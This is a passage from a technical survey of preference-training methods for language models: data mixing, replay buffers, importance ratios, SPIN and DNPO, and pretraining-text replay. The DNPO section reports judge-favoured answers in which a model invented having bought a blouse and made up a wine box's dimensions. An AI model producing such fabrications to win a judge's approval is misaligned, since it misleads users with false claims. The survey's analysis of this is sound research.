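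Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model rarely writes answers that the judge prefers, so it needs varied pairs from other sources to learn those preferences. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes such answers fairly often, and high-quality samples help it more. In their view, Llama-3 began in the later stage, Zephyr reached it after one round on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never did.

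They trained Zephyr on answer pairs written by Llama-3 to separate the effect of the data's qualities from the effect of who wrote it. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these answers to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59% of the time, but the two answers in each pair were more alike. The table shows how many points Zephyr gained from each source.

| Source of pairs | Gain from the start | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
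|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own answers | 5.6 | 12.5 |

The reversal is good evidence that a model benefits from different data at different stages of training, but weaker evidence about variety. Sun and colleagues measured diversity as the gap between the model's probabilities for the two answers in a pair, which may reflect contrast within pairs more than the range of answers in the dataset. In the right-hand column, the model was also training on UltraFeedback for the second time, so it had less left to learn from it.

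Length may also have played a part. Zephyr's starting answers were short. One round on UltraFeedback more than doubled their average length, while a round on the model's own answers increased it by 55%. A judge can't reward fuller answers if the model rarely writes them, which is the same problem of poor coverage.

### A test for when to switch

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for deciding which source to use next:

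1. Take a sample of prompts that already have two answers each in the outside dataset. They used 2,000 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback.
2. Have the current model write two answers to each prompt.
3. Have the judge compare each new answer with each dataset answer, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. If the model's answers win more than half of all comparisons, train on its own answers next. Otherwise, train on the dataset.

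The test costs about 3% as much computing as one pass of training over the full dataset.

The theory behind it is based on an ideal model that gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the judge's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing the probabilities of two answers then reproduces the judge's preference between them. Of the current model and the dataset, the better source of training data is the one whose probabilities rank answers more like the ideal model's. This is hard to measure directly, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own answers a higher probability than the other source's answers. The current model's ranking then matches the judge's exactly when its own answer wins, so its win rate against the dataset measures how often the two rankings match.

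Llama-3 won between 62% and 69% of the comparisons, depending on its earlier training, and Phi-2 won 23% to 25%. Zephyr won 40% at the start and 66% after training on UltraFeedback. The win rate predicted the better data source for the next round in every case except one. After a round on its own answers, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons but then gained more from UltraFeedback (8.5 points) than from its own answers (5.5 points).

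With two more small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test was right in 14 of 15 cases. It was also right in eight of nine cases with SLiC-HF, an older preference-training loss. In the one SLiC-HF failure, the test selected on-policy data for a Llama-3 model already trained on UltraFeedback, and the model's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

A deeper problem is that the test measures quality, although the first stage is supposed to need variety. Zephyr's answers would probably have lost to Llama-3's, which were better than UltraFeedback's chosen answers. A developer following the test would then have trained on Llama-3's answers, but these helped Zephyr no more than its own did. The test may work with UltraFeedback because that dataset happens to be varied as well as reasonably good. It is likely to be less reliable with a narrower dataset.

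It also forces a choice between the two sources. Sun and colleagues suggest that blending them gradually might work better but leave that for later research, and they did not try a batch split evenly between them.

### Designed samplers

HyPO, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one of several methods that combine the sources in more elaborate ways. It runs DPO only on outside pairs. The current model also writes answers during training, but no judge ranks them. The loss uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. These samples can show when probability is moving to answers that nobody ranked, so they help limit drift.

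Shi and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 with DPO-Mix-P, which draws its pairs from two blends of the current model $\pi_\theta$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}^{-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}^{1/2}.$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, and training has raised the probability of answer A from 20% to 50%. The left-hand blend exaggerates that change and gives A 67% of the time. The right-hand blend lies between the models before and after that change and gives A 33% of the time. Comparing the two blends' answers tests whether the model should keep moving in the same direction.

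In Li and Khashabi's experiments, SimpleMix beat HyPO and DPO-Mix-P by an average of 2.4 points on AlpacaEval. (The paper's figure of 3.05 again covers only Tulu.) They ran the competing methods themselves. SimpleMix trained on judged answers from both the model itself and other models, whereas HyPO used no judgments of the model's own answers and DPO-Mix-P used no answers from other models. The result is therefore better evidence for using judged answers from both sources than for choosing simple sampling over designed sampling.

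Kim and colleagues' sampler has the strongest guarantee. It begins with a list of $d$ features that could affect the reward. For each prompt $x$, it chooses a distribution $\pi$ over the possible answers $a$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{a}\;\big(\phi(x,a)-\bar\phi_\pi\big)^{\!\top} V_\pi^{-1}\big(\phi(x,a)-\bar\phi_\pi\big).$$

Here $\phi(x,a)$ lists the features of an answer, $\bar\phi_\pi$ is their average under $\pi$, and $V_\pi$ is their covariance. The expression inside the maximum is large for answers whose features rarely appear in the samples, which are the answers the learner would remain most uncertain about. Minimizing the maximum keeps the sampling from neglecting any answer. A similar calculation then determines how often to use each prompt.

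In the earlier two-answer example, only about 20 of the starting model's 1,000 pairs contained both answers. The design would produce each answer half the time. If half the pairs came from the design and half from the starting model, about 260 would contain both answers, and the typical error in the reward estimate would fall from 0.51 to 0.14. In the proof, pairs from the design ensure that the first update produces a model with good coverage, and pairs from that model then make the second update accurate where the ideal model's answers vary. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, each of the two rounds needs roughly $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

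The equal split in this proof doesn't explain why equal shares did best in SimpleMix, because any other fixed split would change only the constants in the result. UltraFeedback is also far from an optimal design, though its answers from 17 models probably provide some of the same benefit.

### Open recipes

Pan and colleagues modeled their procedure on Tulu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. By their account of Tulu 3, the starting model generates a batch of answers before DPO begins, a judge scores them, and developers mix the resulting pairs with existing outside data. This compromise avoids stopping training to collect new answers, but the on-policy data becomes outdated as the model changes.

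The recipe's preference dataset performs well. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four other open datasets by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B models under identical settings. Both models had already been fine-tuned on Tulu's example answers. The table shows the average over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, math and code.

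| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Tulu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

The Tulu data outperformed UltraFeedback by 2.6 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. This is consistent with answers from a Llama-based model helping another Llama-based model more. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and tasks, and two models are too few to tell.

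Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They scored every pair for task, difficulty, prompt quality and reward. In four of the datasets, including Tulu's and UltraFeedback, a separate reward model agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. For UltraMix, they kept good prompts from useful task categories where the reward model agreed with the label, and removed redundant pairs. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the Tulu dataset, but models trained on it do better on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality or reward alone was not enough.

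They tested these datasets on eight models, so most of the answers were off-policy for any given model. Careful selection can evidently improve a fixed dataset a good deal before anyone adds on-policy answers.

### Why the Llama results disagree

For a Llama model on UltraFeedback, Li and Khashabi found that on-policy data added 2.9 points and off-policy data added 3.5, while Sun and colleagues found gains of 9.5 and 3.1. The results differ mainly in the gain from on-policy data. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the sampling error on each score is only about 1.6 points.

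The two papers shared much of their setup, including a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, one pass over the data in each run and a sampling temperature of 0.7. One used Llama 3.1 and the other Llama 3, but the models started within 0.3 points of each other. Li and Khashabi chose the best and worst of several answers, whereas Sun and colleagues compared only two. That difference should have favored on-policy training in Li and Khashabi's experiments, yet they found the smaller gain.

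The papers also used different values of $\beta$. Li and Khashabi used 0.1, while Sun and colleagues used 0.01. A DPO pair pulls on the model less as the model learns to separate the pair's two answers. After the odds of the chosen answer have grown a thousandfold, a pair keeps 97% of its initial pull at $\beta = 0.01$ but only 67% at $\beta = 0.1$. A higher $\beta$ might therefore limit the gains from whichever source works better. Tulu and Zephyr also fit this pattern. Both started near 8% without preference training, but off-policy data added 12.7 points for Zephyr and only 5.7 for Tulu, while on-policy data added 5.6 points for Zephyr and 6.7 for Tulu.

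But $\beta$ can't be the whole explanation, because the half-and-half mixture still raised Tulu's score by 12.1 points at $\beta = 0.1$. Li and Khashabi also tried 0.01 in early runs before settling on 0.1.

The judge is a more promising explanation. PairRM ranked Llama-3's answers above UltraFeedback's 62% of the time. Under Li and Khashabi's much larger reward model, Llama-3.1's answers at temperature 1 averaged −9.4, and the half-and-half mixture averaged −3.4. If that model rated the outside answers much higher than Llama-3.1's, the switching test would have selected off-policy data under it and on-policy data under PairRM.

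The scores are not quite consistent, however. If half the mixture averaged −9.4, the outside half would have to average +2.7. Pan and colleagues used the same reward model and found that the best of five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt averaged only −0.9. Some of the difference must come from elsewhere, perhaps from better on-policy answers at the lower temperature used in the mixture. Settling the question would require one set of runs that changes only the judge and another that changes only $\beta$.

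Differences in evaluation settings make it even harder to compare papers. The same untrained Tulu model scores 8.5% in Li and Khashabi's paper and 12.7% in Pan and colleagues', which used a different method to generate the test answers. AlpacaEval also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, and most of the evidence on mixing comes from benchmarks scored by models in this way. If the judge used in training favors the same kinds of answers as the benchmark's judge, a data source could look better than people would find it.

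Most of these results also cover only one or two rounds. UltraFeedback's answers stay the same while the model improves, so a share of outside data that works at first may become too large. After one round of training on its own answers, Llama-3 gained 2.3 points from UltraFeedback, compared with 10.5 from a new batch of its own answers.

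## Reusing answers from earlier rounds

A model's earlier answers go out of date as the model improves, just as a public dataset does. But reusing them requires no new generation, and a judge has usually scored them already.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, gives an early example of why developers reuse answers from earlier rounds. In each round, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the newest model, picked the best with a reward model and fine-tuned on those. Through the third version, the selected answers came only from the version just before. The models improved overall, but the report describes a "regression in some capabilities". For example, the third version struggled more than earlier ones to write rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds, which it says fixed these problems and considerably improved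 performance.

The evidence for this is thin. Meta noticed the regression by reading outputs, and the report gives no figures for the improvement. It also says that each new version started from the base model, so the weights carried nothing over from earlier rounds, and a skill missing from the latest winners could easily disappear. A pipeline that continues from the previous round's weights may forget less. Meta's next report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes another approach that might help. The samples usually came from the best model of the previous round, but sometimes from whichever version was best at a particular skill.

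Keeping old winners can also slow the model's progress. In the earlier example, 10% of answers have a trait and the judge gives those answers three times the weight of others. If each model reproduces its training data exactly, training on only the newest winners raises the trait to 96% in five rounds, while training on equal batches of winners from every round so far raises it to only 58%. Reaching 90% then takes more than 50 rounds instead of four. Accumulated data are useful in a loop without a judge because they keep the model from changing, but here they slow a change that the developer wants. Ranking old and new answers together and keeping only the best would reduce this delay.

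### How a replay buffer works

Reinforcement learning has a standard tool for reusing old samples, called a replay buffer. It works in four steps:

1. **Store.** After the judge scores an answer, the training program saves the prompt, the answer, the score and the current step number. It also saves the probability that the model gave the answer when writing it.
2. **Draw.** For each update, the program draws some entries from the buffer, either at random or by priority. If entry $i$ has priority $p_i$, its chance of selection is proportional to $p_i^{\alpha}$. Every entry is equally likely at $\alpha = 0$, and an entry with twice the priority comes up twice as often at $\alpha = 1$.
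3. **Correct.** The loss adjusts each answer's weight to account for how much the model has changed since writing it.
4. **Discard.** The program removes the oldest entries when the buffer is full, or removes entries that pass an age limit or have the lowest priority.

### The importance ratio

The correction in the third step uses the importance ratio, which is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it:

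$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the old model gave a correct answer A half the time and a wrong answer B the other half, and the current model gives A 80% of the time. The ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Half the stored answers are correct, and weighting them by 1.6 gives $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$, which is the current model's accuracy.

Now suppose the old model gave A only 1% of the time and the current model gives it half the time. The ratio is 50 for A and about 0.5 for B. Among 1,000 stored answers, about 10 are A, and those 10 carry half the total weight. The buffer could easily contain 7 or 13 of them instead, and the estimate of the current model's accuracy would then be 35% or 65% rather than 50%.

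The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of fresh answers that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)} \;\le\; n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{now}}\|\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

The 1,000 stored answers are worth about 735 fresh ones in the first example and about 40 in the second. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the upper bound on the right. By that bound, 1,000 stored answers are worth at most 7 fresh ones at a KL divergence of 5.

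Long answers make the problem worse because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 200 tokens has become 3% more likely, the whole answer has become about 369 times as likely. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which the average ratio between the trained model and its starting model exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

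Most training programs therefore calculate the ratio for each token separately and limit its effect. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) stop increasing a token's probability in a good answer once its ratio passes 1.28, and stop reducing it in a bad answer once its ratio falls below 0.8. This prevents extreme updates, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make old answers equivalent to new ones.

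The DPO loss also contains probability ratios, but they compare the current model with the reference model, so they don't correct for an answer's age. Learning the judge's preferences doesn't require this correction, because under the Bradley-Terry model the label on a pair depends only on the two answers' rewards, not on where they came from. An old pair's label can therefore stay accurate even when the pair is no longer relevant to the current model.

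### Replay in DICE

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested replay in iterative DPO. Its method, DICE, starts with a DPO-trained model and scores each answer by how much more probable DPO made it, minus a penalty for length, so it needs no outside judge. In each round, the model writes 16 answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. For replay, a share $\gamma$ of the round's 9,600 pairs comes from the preference dataset used in the original DPO training.

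Chen and colleagues used two models already trained on UltraFeedback, one based on Zephyr and the other on Llama-3-8B. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

| Model | Start | DICE, round 1 | DICE, round 2 | Old pairs only, round 1 | Old pairs only, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3 | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 22.5% |

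Of the five shares of old pairs tested on Zephyr over two rounds (0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), 50% worked best. But adding old pairs made almost no difference in the first round, when Zephyr scored 18.9% without them and 19.0% with half. They helped more without the length penalty, raising the score from 13.3% to 15.9%. The old pairs may partly have made up for a bad judge, since they were the only training data labeled outside the loop.

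In DICE, training only on old pairs ruined Zephyr in the second round but not Llama-3. Overfitting is a likely cause, because that Zephyr model had already trained on UltraFeedback before the experiment. Sun and colleagues' Zephyr had not, and it improved in its second round on the same dataset.

Replay did not make the loop improve indefinitely either. Chen and colleagues saw no continued gains beyond three rounds.

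### Keeping every pair or only the newest

Iterative DPO recipes differ in how much earlier data they keep. Dong and colleagues describe a loop that starts with any existing preference dataset, adds the new pairs from each round and updates the model on everything collected so far. The algorithm analyzed by Kim and colleagues uses only the newest batch. DICE combines the newest batch with the original dataset and drops the pairs from the rounds in between. Like Dong and colleagues' loop, the online algorithm in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* keeps every pair, but it uses them to refit a reward model, which then guides the update.

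In the earlier coverage example, the third round's pairs alone gave an error of 0.11 in the reward estimate, and combining all three rounds would reduce it to 0.09. This suggests that the old pairs help only modestly, even though they triple the training data, because the early batches contained few useful comparisons.

Reusing earlier answers probably helps most when a model has to learn the preferences from scratch. A newly fitted reward model needs to recognize poor answers as well as good ones, and so does a language model that restarts from its original weights. Tang and colleagues found that a starting model learned very little from pairs written by a fully trained model. A model that continues from its latest weights has already learned from the early pairs, so it should depend on them less.

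The choice of reference model also affects how strongly old pairs influence training. With a fixed reference, a pair's influence weakens as the model learns it. DICE resets the reference to the latest model each round, so every pair starts again at full influence, even if the model has already learned it. Resetting doesn't explain Zephyr's collapse, though, because a run on old pairs without the new reference ended almost as low, at 5.0%.

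### Replay when a program can check the answers

Most recent work on replay concerns mathematics, puzzles and other tasks with checkable results. Much of it builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. The size of each change depends on the answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

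GRPO normally discards answers after one or a few updates. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning for language models is still overwhelmingly on-policy. But generating answers can take more than 80% of the computation, so reusing them could save much of it.

Arnal and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, studied how much reuse is worthwhile. Reusing answers saves generation, but old answers make the updates noisier, and frequent reuse leaves less variety in the data. In their mathematical model, as *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary, explains, the best average number of uses per answer is

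$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{c + 1/h}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the compute needed to generate an answer relative to training on it, $h$ is the number of steps an answer stays in the buffer, and $c$ measures how correlated the errors from different stored answers are. With $\mu = 3$, $h = 10$ and $c = 0.2$, each answer should get about three uses. If $\mu$ quadruples, the best number of uses doubles.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. The usual setup had six workers generating answers for every two training the model, while one good replay setup had five for every three. If a training step takes 1 unit of compute, the total per update falls from 4 units to 2.7. The model learned slightly less from each update, but with replay it reached the same accuracy using up to 40% less compute. Larger buffers made learning slower but more stable. Replay also helped preserve variety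 in the answers, improving single-attempt accuracy less than the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct.

Yoo and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with GRPO and found that simple replay could do harm. The simple versions drew the whole batch from a pool of fresh and old answers. Their own method kept every fresh answer with a nonzero advantage and added half as many stored ones, favoring those with large advantages. All versions discarded answers more than 10 steps old.

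With the 4-billion-parameter model, simple replay did worse than no replay, while the paper's method gained 1.7 points. But that gain is small compared with the variation among the three training runs (standard deviations of 1.0 points without replay and 2.3 with it). The replay runs also trained on more tokens. At equal training compute, the lead on four contest benchmarks was only 0.75 points. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

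The age limit for replayed answers also affected accuracy. In single runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 15.8% without replay, 16.6% with a 10-step limit and 15.3% with a 60-step limit.

Ma and colleagues replaced the hard limit with gradual decay. Their priority is

$$p_i = |r_i|\,e^{-\Delta_i/\tau},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, $\Delta_i$ is the answer's age in steps and $\tau$ is usually 500. (They also add a tiny constant to the reward so that no priority starts at zero.) The priority halves about every 350 steps. They used REINFORCE++, another on-policy method, and made two extra updates from the buffer for each batch of new answers.

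On all seven main tasks, replay scored above the on-policy baseline with decay and below it without decay. The gains from replay with decay varied widely. A 7-billion-parameter model answering questions with a search engine rose from 51% to 74%, but a model solving geometry problems from images gained less than one point. These are peak scores, which make unstable runs look better than they are. The largest reported improvement, 367% on a box-pushing puzzle, is partly an artifact of a scale that starts at −1. The score rose from 0.49 to 2.30, and shifting the scale to start at zero would reduce the improvement to 121%.

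The decay rate had to suit the task. On that puzzle, $\tau = 1500$ failed as badly as no decay, but the same setting worked well on a navigation task. Decay did not help on grade-school mathematics, where the model already solved more than 93% of problems, or on a simple grid task, where replay made training temporarily unstable.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BAPO in *Buffer Matters*, a method that treats hard prompts differently from good answers. When the model does badly on a prompt, BAPO stores the prompt, later has the current model try it again, and trains on the new attempts if they do better. It then fills any remaining space in the batch with answers from the last three steps, chosen from prompts of suitable difficulty.

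On Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.3% when trained with BAPO and 49.4% with GRPO. BAPO's score fell to 47.8% without the new attempts at hard prompts and to 51.6% without the stored answers. Both evidently contributed to the gain, but the new attempts mattered more.

The table compares some of the results. "Other replay" means a simple baseline in the first two papers and an earlier replay method, RePO, in the third.

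| Source | Model and task | No replay | Other replay | Proposed replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B, mathematics | 11.2% | 11.3–11.4% | 11.8% |
| Yoo and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 27.8% | 26.0–26.9% | 29.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, search questions | 50.8% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, contest mathematics | 20.5% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
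| Wan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | 51.6% | 50.5% | 56.0% |

BAPO needed 8% more generated answers than GRPO in the last of these experiments. DAPO, an on-policy method that keeps generating until it has prompts with mixed results, reached 54.2% but needed 2.6 times as many answers as BAPO.

The age limits in these papers range from three steps to a decay over hundreds of steps. They conflict less than they appear to, because the number of steps only roughly measures how much the model has changed. A larger learning rate or an easier task can change the model more in 10 steps than another setup does in 100. Zheng, Zhao and Chen argue that stale data can be as informative as on-policy data when the training algorithm can tolerate it.

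### What carries over to preference pairs

A correct solution to a mathematics problem stays correct however old it is. If the model still fails the problem, a stored solution can serve as the chosen answer in a pair that could not otherwise be formed. *ExGRPO* (2025) similarly reports that reusing lucky early successes stabilized the training of a Llama 3.1 8B base model. *RLEP* (2025) goes further by restarting training from scratch and mixing new attempts with solutions saved from a finished run.

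A reused answer's recorded advantage can become outdated. The one correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, but if the model later solves the problem half the time, that answer's advantage should be only 1. Yoo and colleagues keep the old value because updating it would require generating a new group of answers.

Preference pairs don't have this problem, since their labels don't depend on a group average. But the model may no longer write anything like either answer in an old pair. Suppose a judge gave two early answers scores of 5 and 2, and the model now usually writes answers that score 7. The label is still right, but learning to prefer the 5 over the 2 does little to help the model get from 7 to 8. If the judge has changed as well, the label may be wrong. The Llama 2 developers scored samples with the best reward model available at the time, so old answers would need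 new scores to be comparable with later ones.

Storing individual answers may therefore be better than storing finished pairs. An old answer can go back among the candidates for the judge to compare with new ones. An old answer that scored 5 would lose to a new one that scored 7, but an unusually good old answer could still win and become the chosen answer in a useful pair. This requires another judgment but no generation. The mathematics experiments didn't test this on open-ended answers, so it remains an extrapolation.

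Returning to hard prompts should carry over more easily because it doesn't reuse stale answers. If the judge scored every answer to a prompt poorly, the developer can save the prompt and try it again in a later round. *ExGRPO* also removes prompts from the buffer once the model has mastered them. In its experiments, a 50% replay share worked better than 25%. An even split also worked best in DICE, although the two methods store very different things.

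The age limits are harder to transfer because a round of DICE lasts 300 updates. By the end of a round, even the newest pairs are far older than Yoo and colleagues' limit of 10 steps. A developer who wants fresher data would have to shorten the rounds and lose some of the savings from working in rounds.

Some direct evidence suggests that replay can work for preference training. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) used a replay buffer for both preference training and mathematics, with a loss designed for off-policy data. Across their tasks, they report that their method trained at least four times as fast as methods such as online DPO, with better results. Favoring recent and high-reward answers improved the results further as they generated more data. Part of the speed came from generating answers and training at the same time, which a buffer makes possible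 even without reusing answers.

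## Adding human-written text

Unlike a model's earlier answers, human text can contain facts and skills that the model never had. In a loop without a judge, fresh human text also limits drift. During preference training, developers can use a human answer as the chosen answer in a preference pair, which shows the model how to respond to a particular prompt. They can also train the model to imitate human text alongside the preference updates, which mostly protects abilities that the judge never tests.

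### The human answer as the chosen one

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, a method that needs no judge. It starts from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes an answer to each prompt in the example dataset.
2. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen one, and the model's own answer becomes the rejected one.
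3. The model trains on these pairs with what is essentially the DPO loss. The reference is the model as it stood at the start of the round.

If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers and $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$ in DPO. This is Pan and colleagues' formula for ideal DPO training, with the current model as both the reference and the source of the rejected answers.

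Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, the ratio is 1 everywhere and training no longer changes the model. Until then, training moves the model toward the dataset, even where the model is better. Suppose the human answers to a problem are right 80% of the time and $\lambda = 2$. A model that is right half the time improves to 67% in one round and 74% in the next, but a model that is already right 90% of the time drops to 86% in one round. In principle, SPIN can't take a model beyond its dataset, and Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

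The fixed point is the same for every $\lambda$, but ideal updates approach it only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Below that, each correction overshoots by more than the last. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the model that is right half the time would be right nearly 100% of the time after the first round and nearly 0% after the second. Real runs don't swing like this, presumably because training stops well short of the minimum.

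The main experiment started with a version of Zephyr that had been fine-tuned but not preference-trained, and used 50,000 prompts from its fine-tuning dataset, UltraChat. Over four rounds, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two together about 1. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than 1 point. From the second round on, SPIN had a higher average than a DPO version of the same model trained on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.

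These were strong results for early 2024, but they provide little evidence about human writing. The paper describes the dataset's answers as human, but OpenAI's chat models generated UltraChat's conversations. The experiment therefore shows a small model catching up with text from a stronger one. This doesn't affect the theory, which doesn't depend on who wrote the answers.

### When the model's answer is better

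Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, questioned SPIN's rule of always preferring the dataset's answer to the model's. They had GPT-4o-mini compare the two, and in every round it rated about 30% of the model's answers as equal or better, though SPIN trains the model away from those answers too.

Their method, DNPO, scores both answers with GPT-4o-mini and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen. A second problem was that SPIN's answers barely changed after the first round, even though they were still far from the dataset's. To address this, DNPO adds learned noise to the reference model's predictions for the rejected answer. This lowers that answer's reference probability, so the answer appears to have become more likely and the loss pushes it down harder.

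Yang and colleagues attribute the stalling to a large initial gap between the probabilities of the two answers. That explanation is doubtful, because the loss measures change since the start of the round, so it begins at 0.693 whatever the gap is. Still, the noise seems to have helped, since each of the two changes improved the results when they added it to SPIN separately.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

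| Model | Start | SPIN, best round | SPIN, final | DNPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 58.7 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 61.2 |

SPIN did much worse here than in the original paper. Zephyr gained less than 1 point and then lost it, and its grade-school math score fell by 3 points in the first round, whereas Chen, Deng and colleagues had reported a gain of more than 10. Yang and colleagues used 20,000 prompts instead of 50,000, which may explain the difference.

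Some of the answers that GPT-4o-mini counted as better were made up. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. In the dataset's answer, the assistant says it can't buy clothes, while the answer judged better praises a blouse as if the model had bought it. Another prompt asks for a description of a wooden wine box without giving any details. The SPIN model replied that it didn't have the details, while the DNPO model made up the box's dimensions. Using a judge removes SPIN's ceiling, but the model can then learn to give bad answers that the judge rates highly.

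### Pretraining text alongside the reward

Imitating human text during preference training goes back at least to InstructGPT, the models that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI trained GPT-3 against a reward model and found that its scores on several public language tests fell, a cost it called an "alignment tax". To reduce that cost, it added pretraining text to the objective:

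$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big].$$

The first part is the usual reward minus a KL penalty, measured from the fine-tuned starting model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for giving a high probability to passages $z$ from the pretraining data, which no judge evaluates.

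The pretraining term reduced the performance losses on every test, and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the model outperformed the original GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. OpenAI found a value of $\gamma$ that reversed the losses on both reading tests with very little loss of reward. Strengthening the KL penalty instead of adding the pretraining term reduced reward a lot and never fully restored either score. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 rather than the fine-tuned model gave similar results.

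A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies to answers to users' prompts, where the trainers want the model to change, while the pretraining term applies to other text. This also helps explain why the pretraining term caused so little dilution. Adding it made little difference to how often human raters preferred the model's answers. In the earlier loop with reference samples, the added samples answered the same prompts as the judged answers, so the two competed directly for probability. Web pages compete with answers to users' prompts only through the model's shared weights.

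### Can pretraining text improve the new task?

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that general text can help with the task being learned as well as with older ones. Kotha and Liang pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of math, code or instruction-following data. In some runs, they replaced a share of the fine-tuning steps with more web text and shortened pretraining to match, so that every run used 4 billion tokens in total.

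They measured the benefit as data efficiency. A value of 1.5 means that ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.5 times as much task data to predict held-out task text equally well. With the best share of web text, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for math and 1.09 for code. (The paper's introductory figure lists the 1.87 as the math result instead.) Web text helped most when the task was rare in pretraining. When they moved three quarters of the task data into pretraining, web text stopped helping and sometimes hurt.

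In two tests on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, mixing in general conversations raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5 points from 32.9%, and mixing in web text raised accuracy on common-sense questions in Basque by up to 2 points. However, training on the extra text takes more steps, twice as many when the replay share is one half.

This is only indirect evidence about preference training, which Kotha and Liang did not test. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning suffers from brief instability at the start and from overfitting to a small dataset. Offline DPO with several passes over a few thousand pairs could have the same problems, while a loop that generates new answers every round should have less of them. InstructGPT is the closer comparison, and its added pretraining text protected old abilities without noticeably improving the new behavior.

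### Forgetting less by training on current answers

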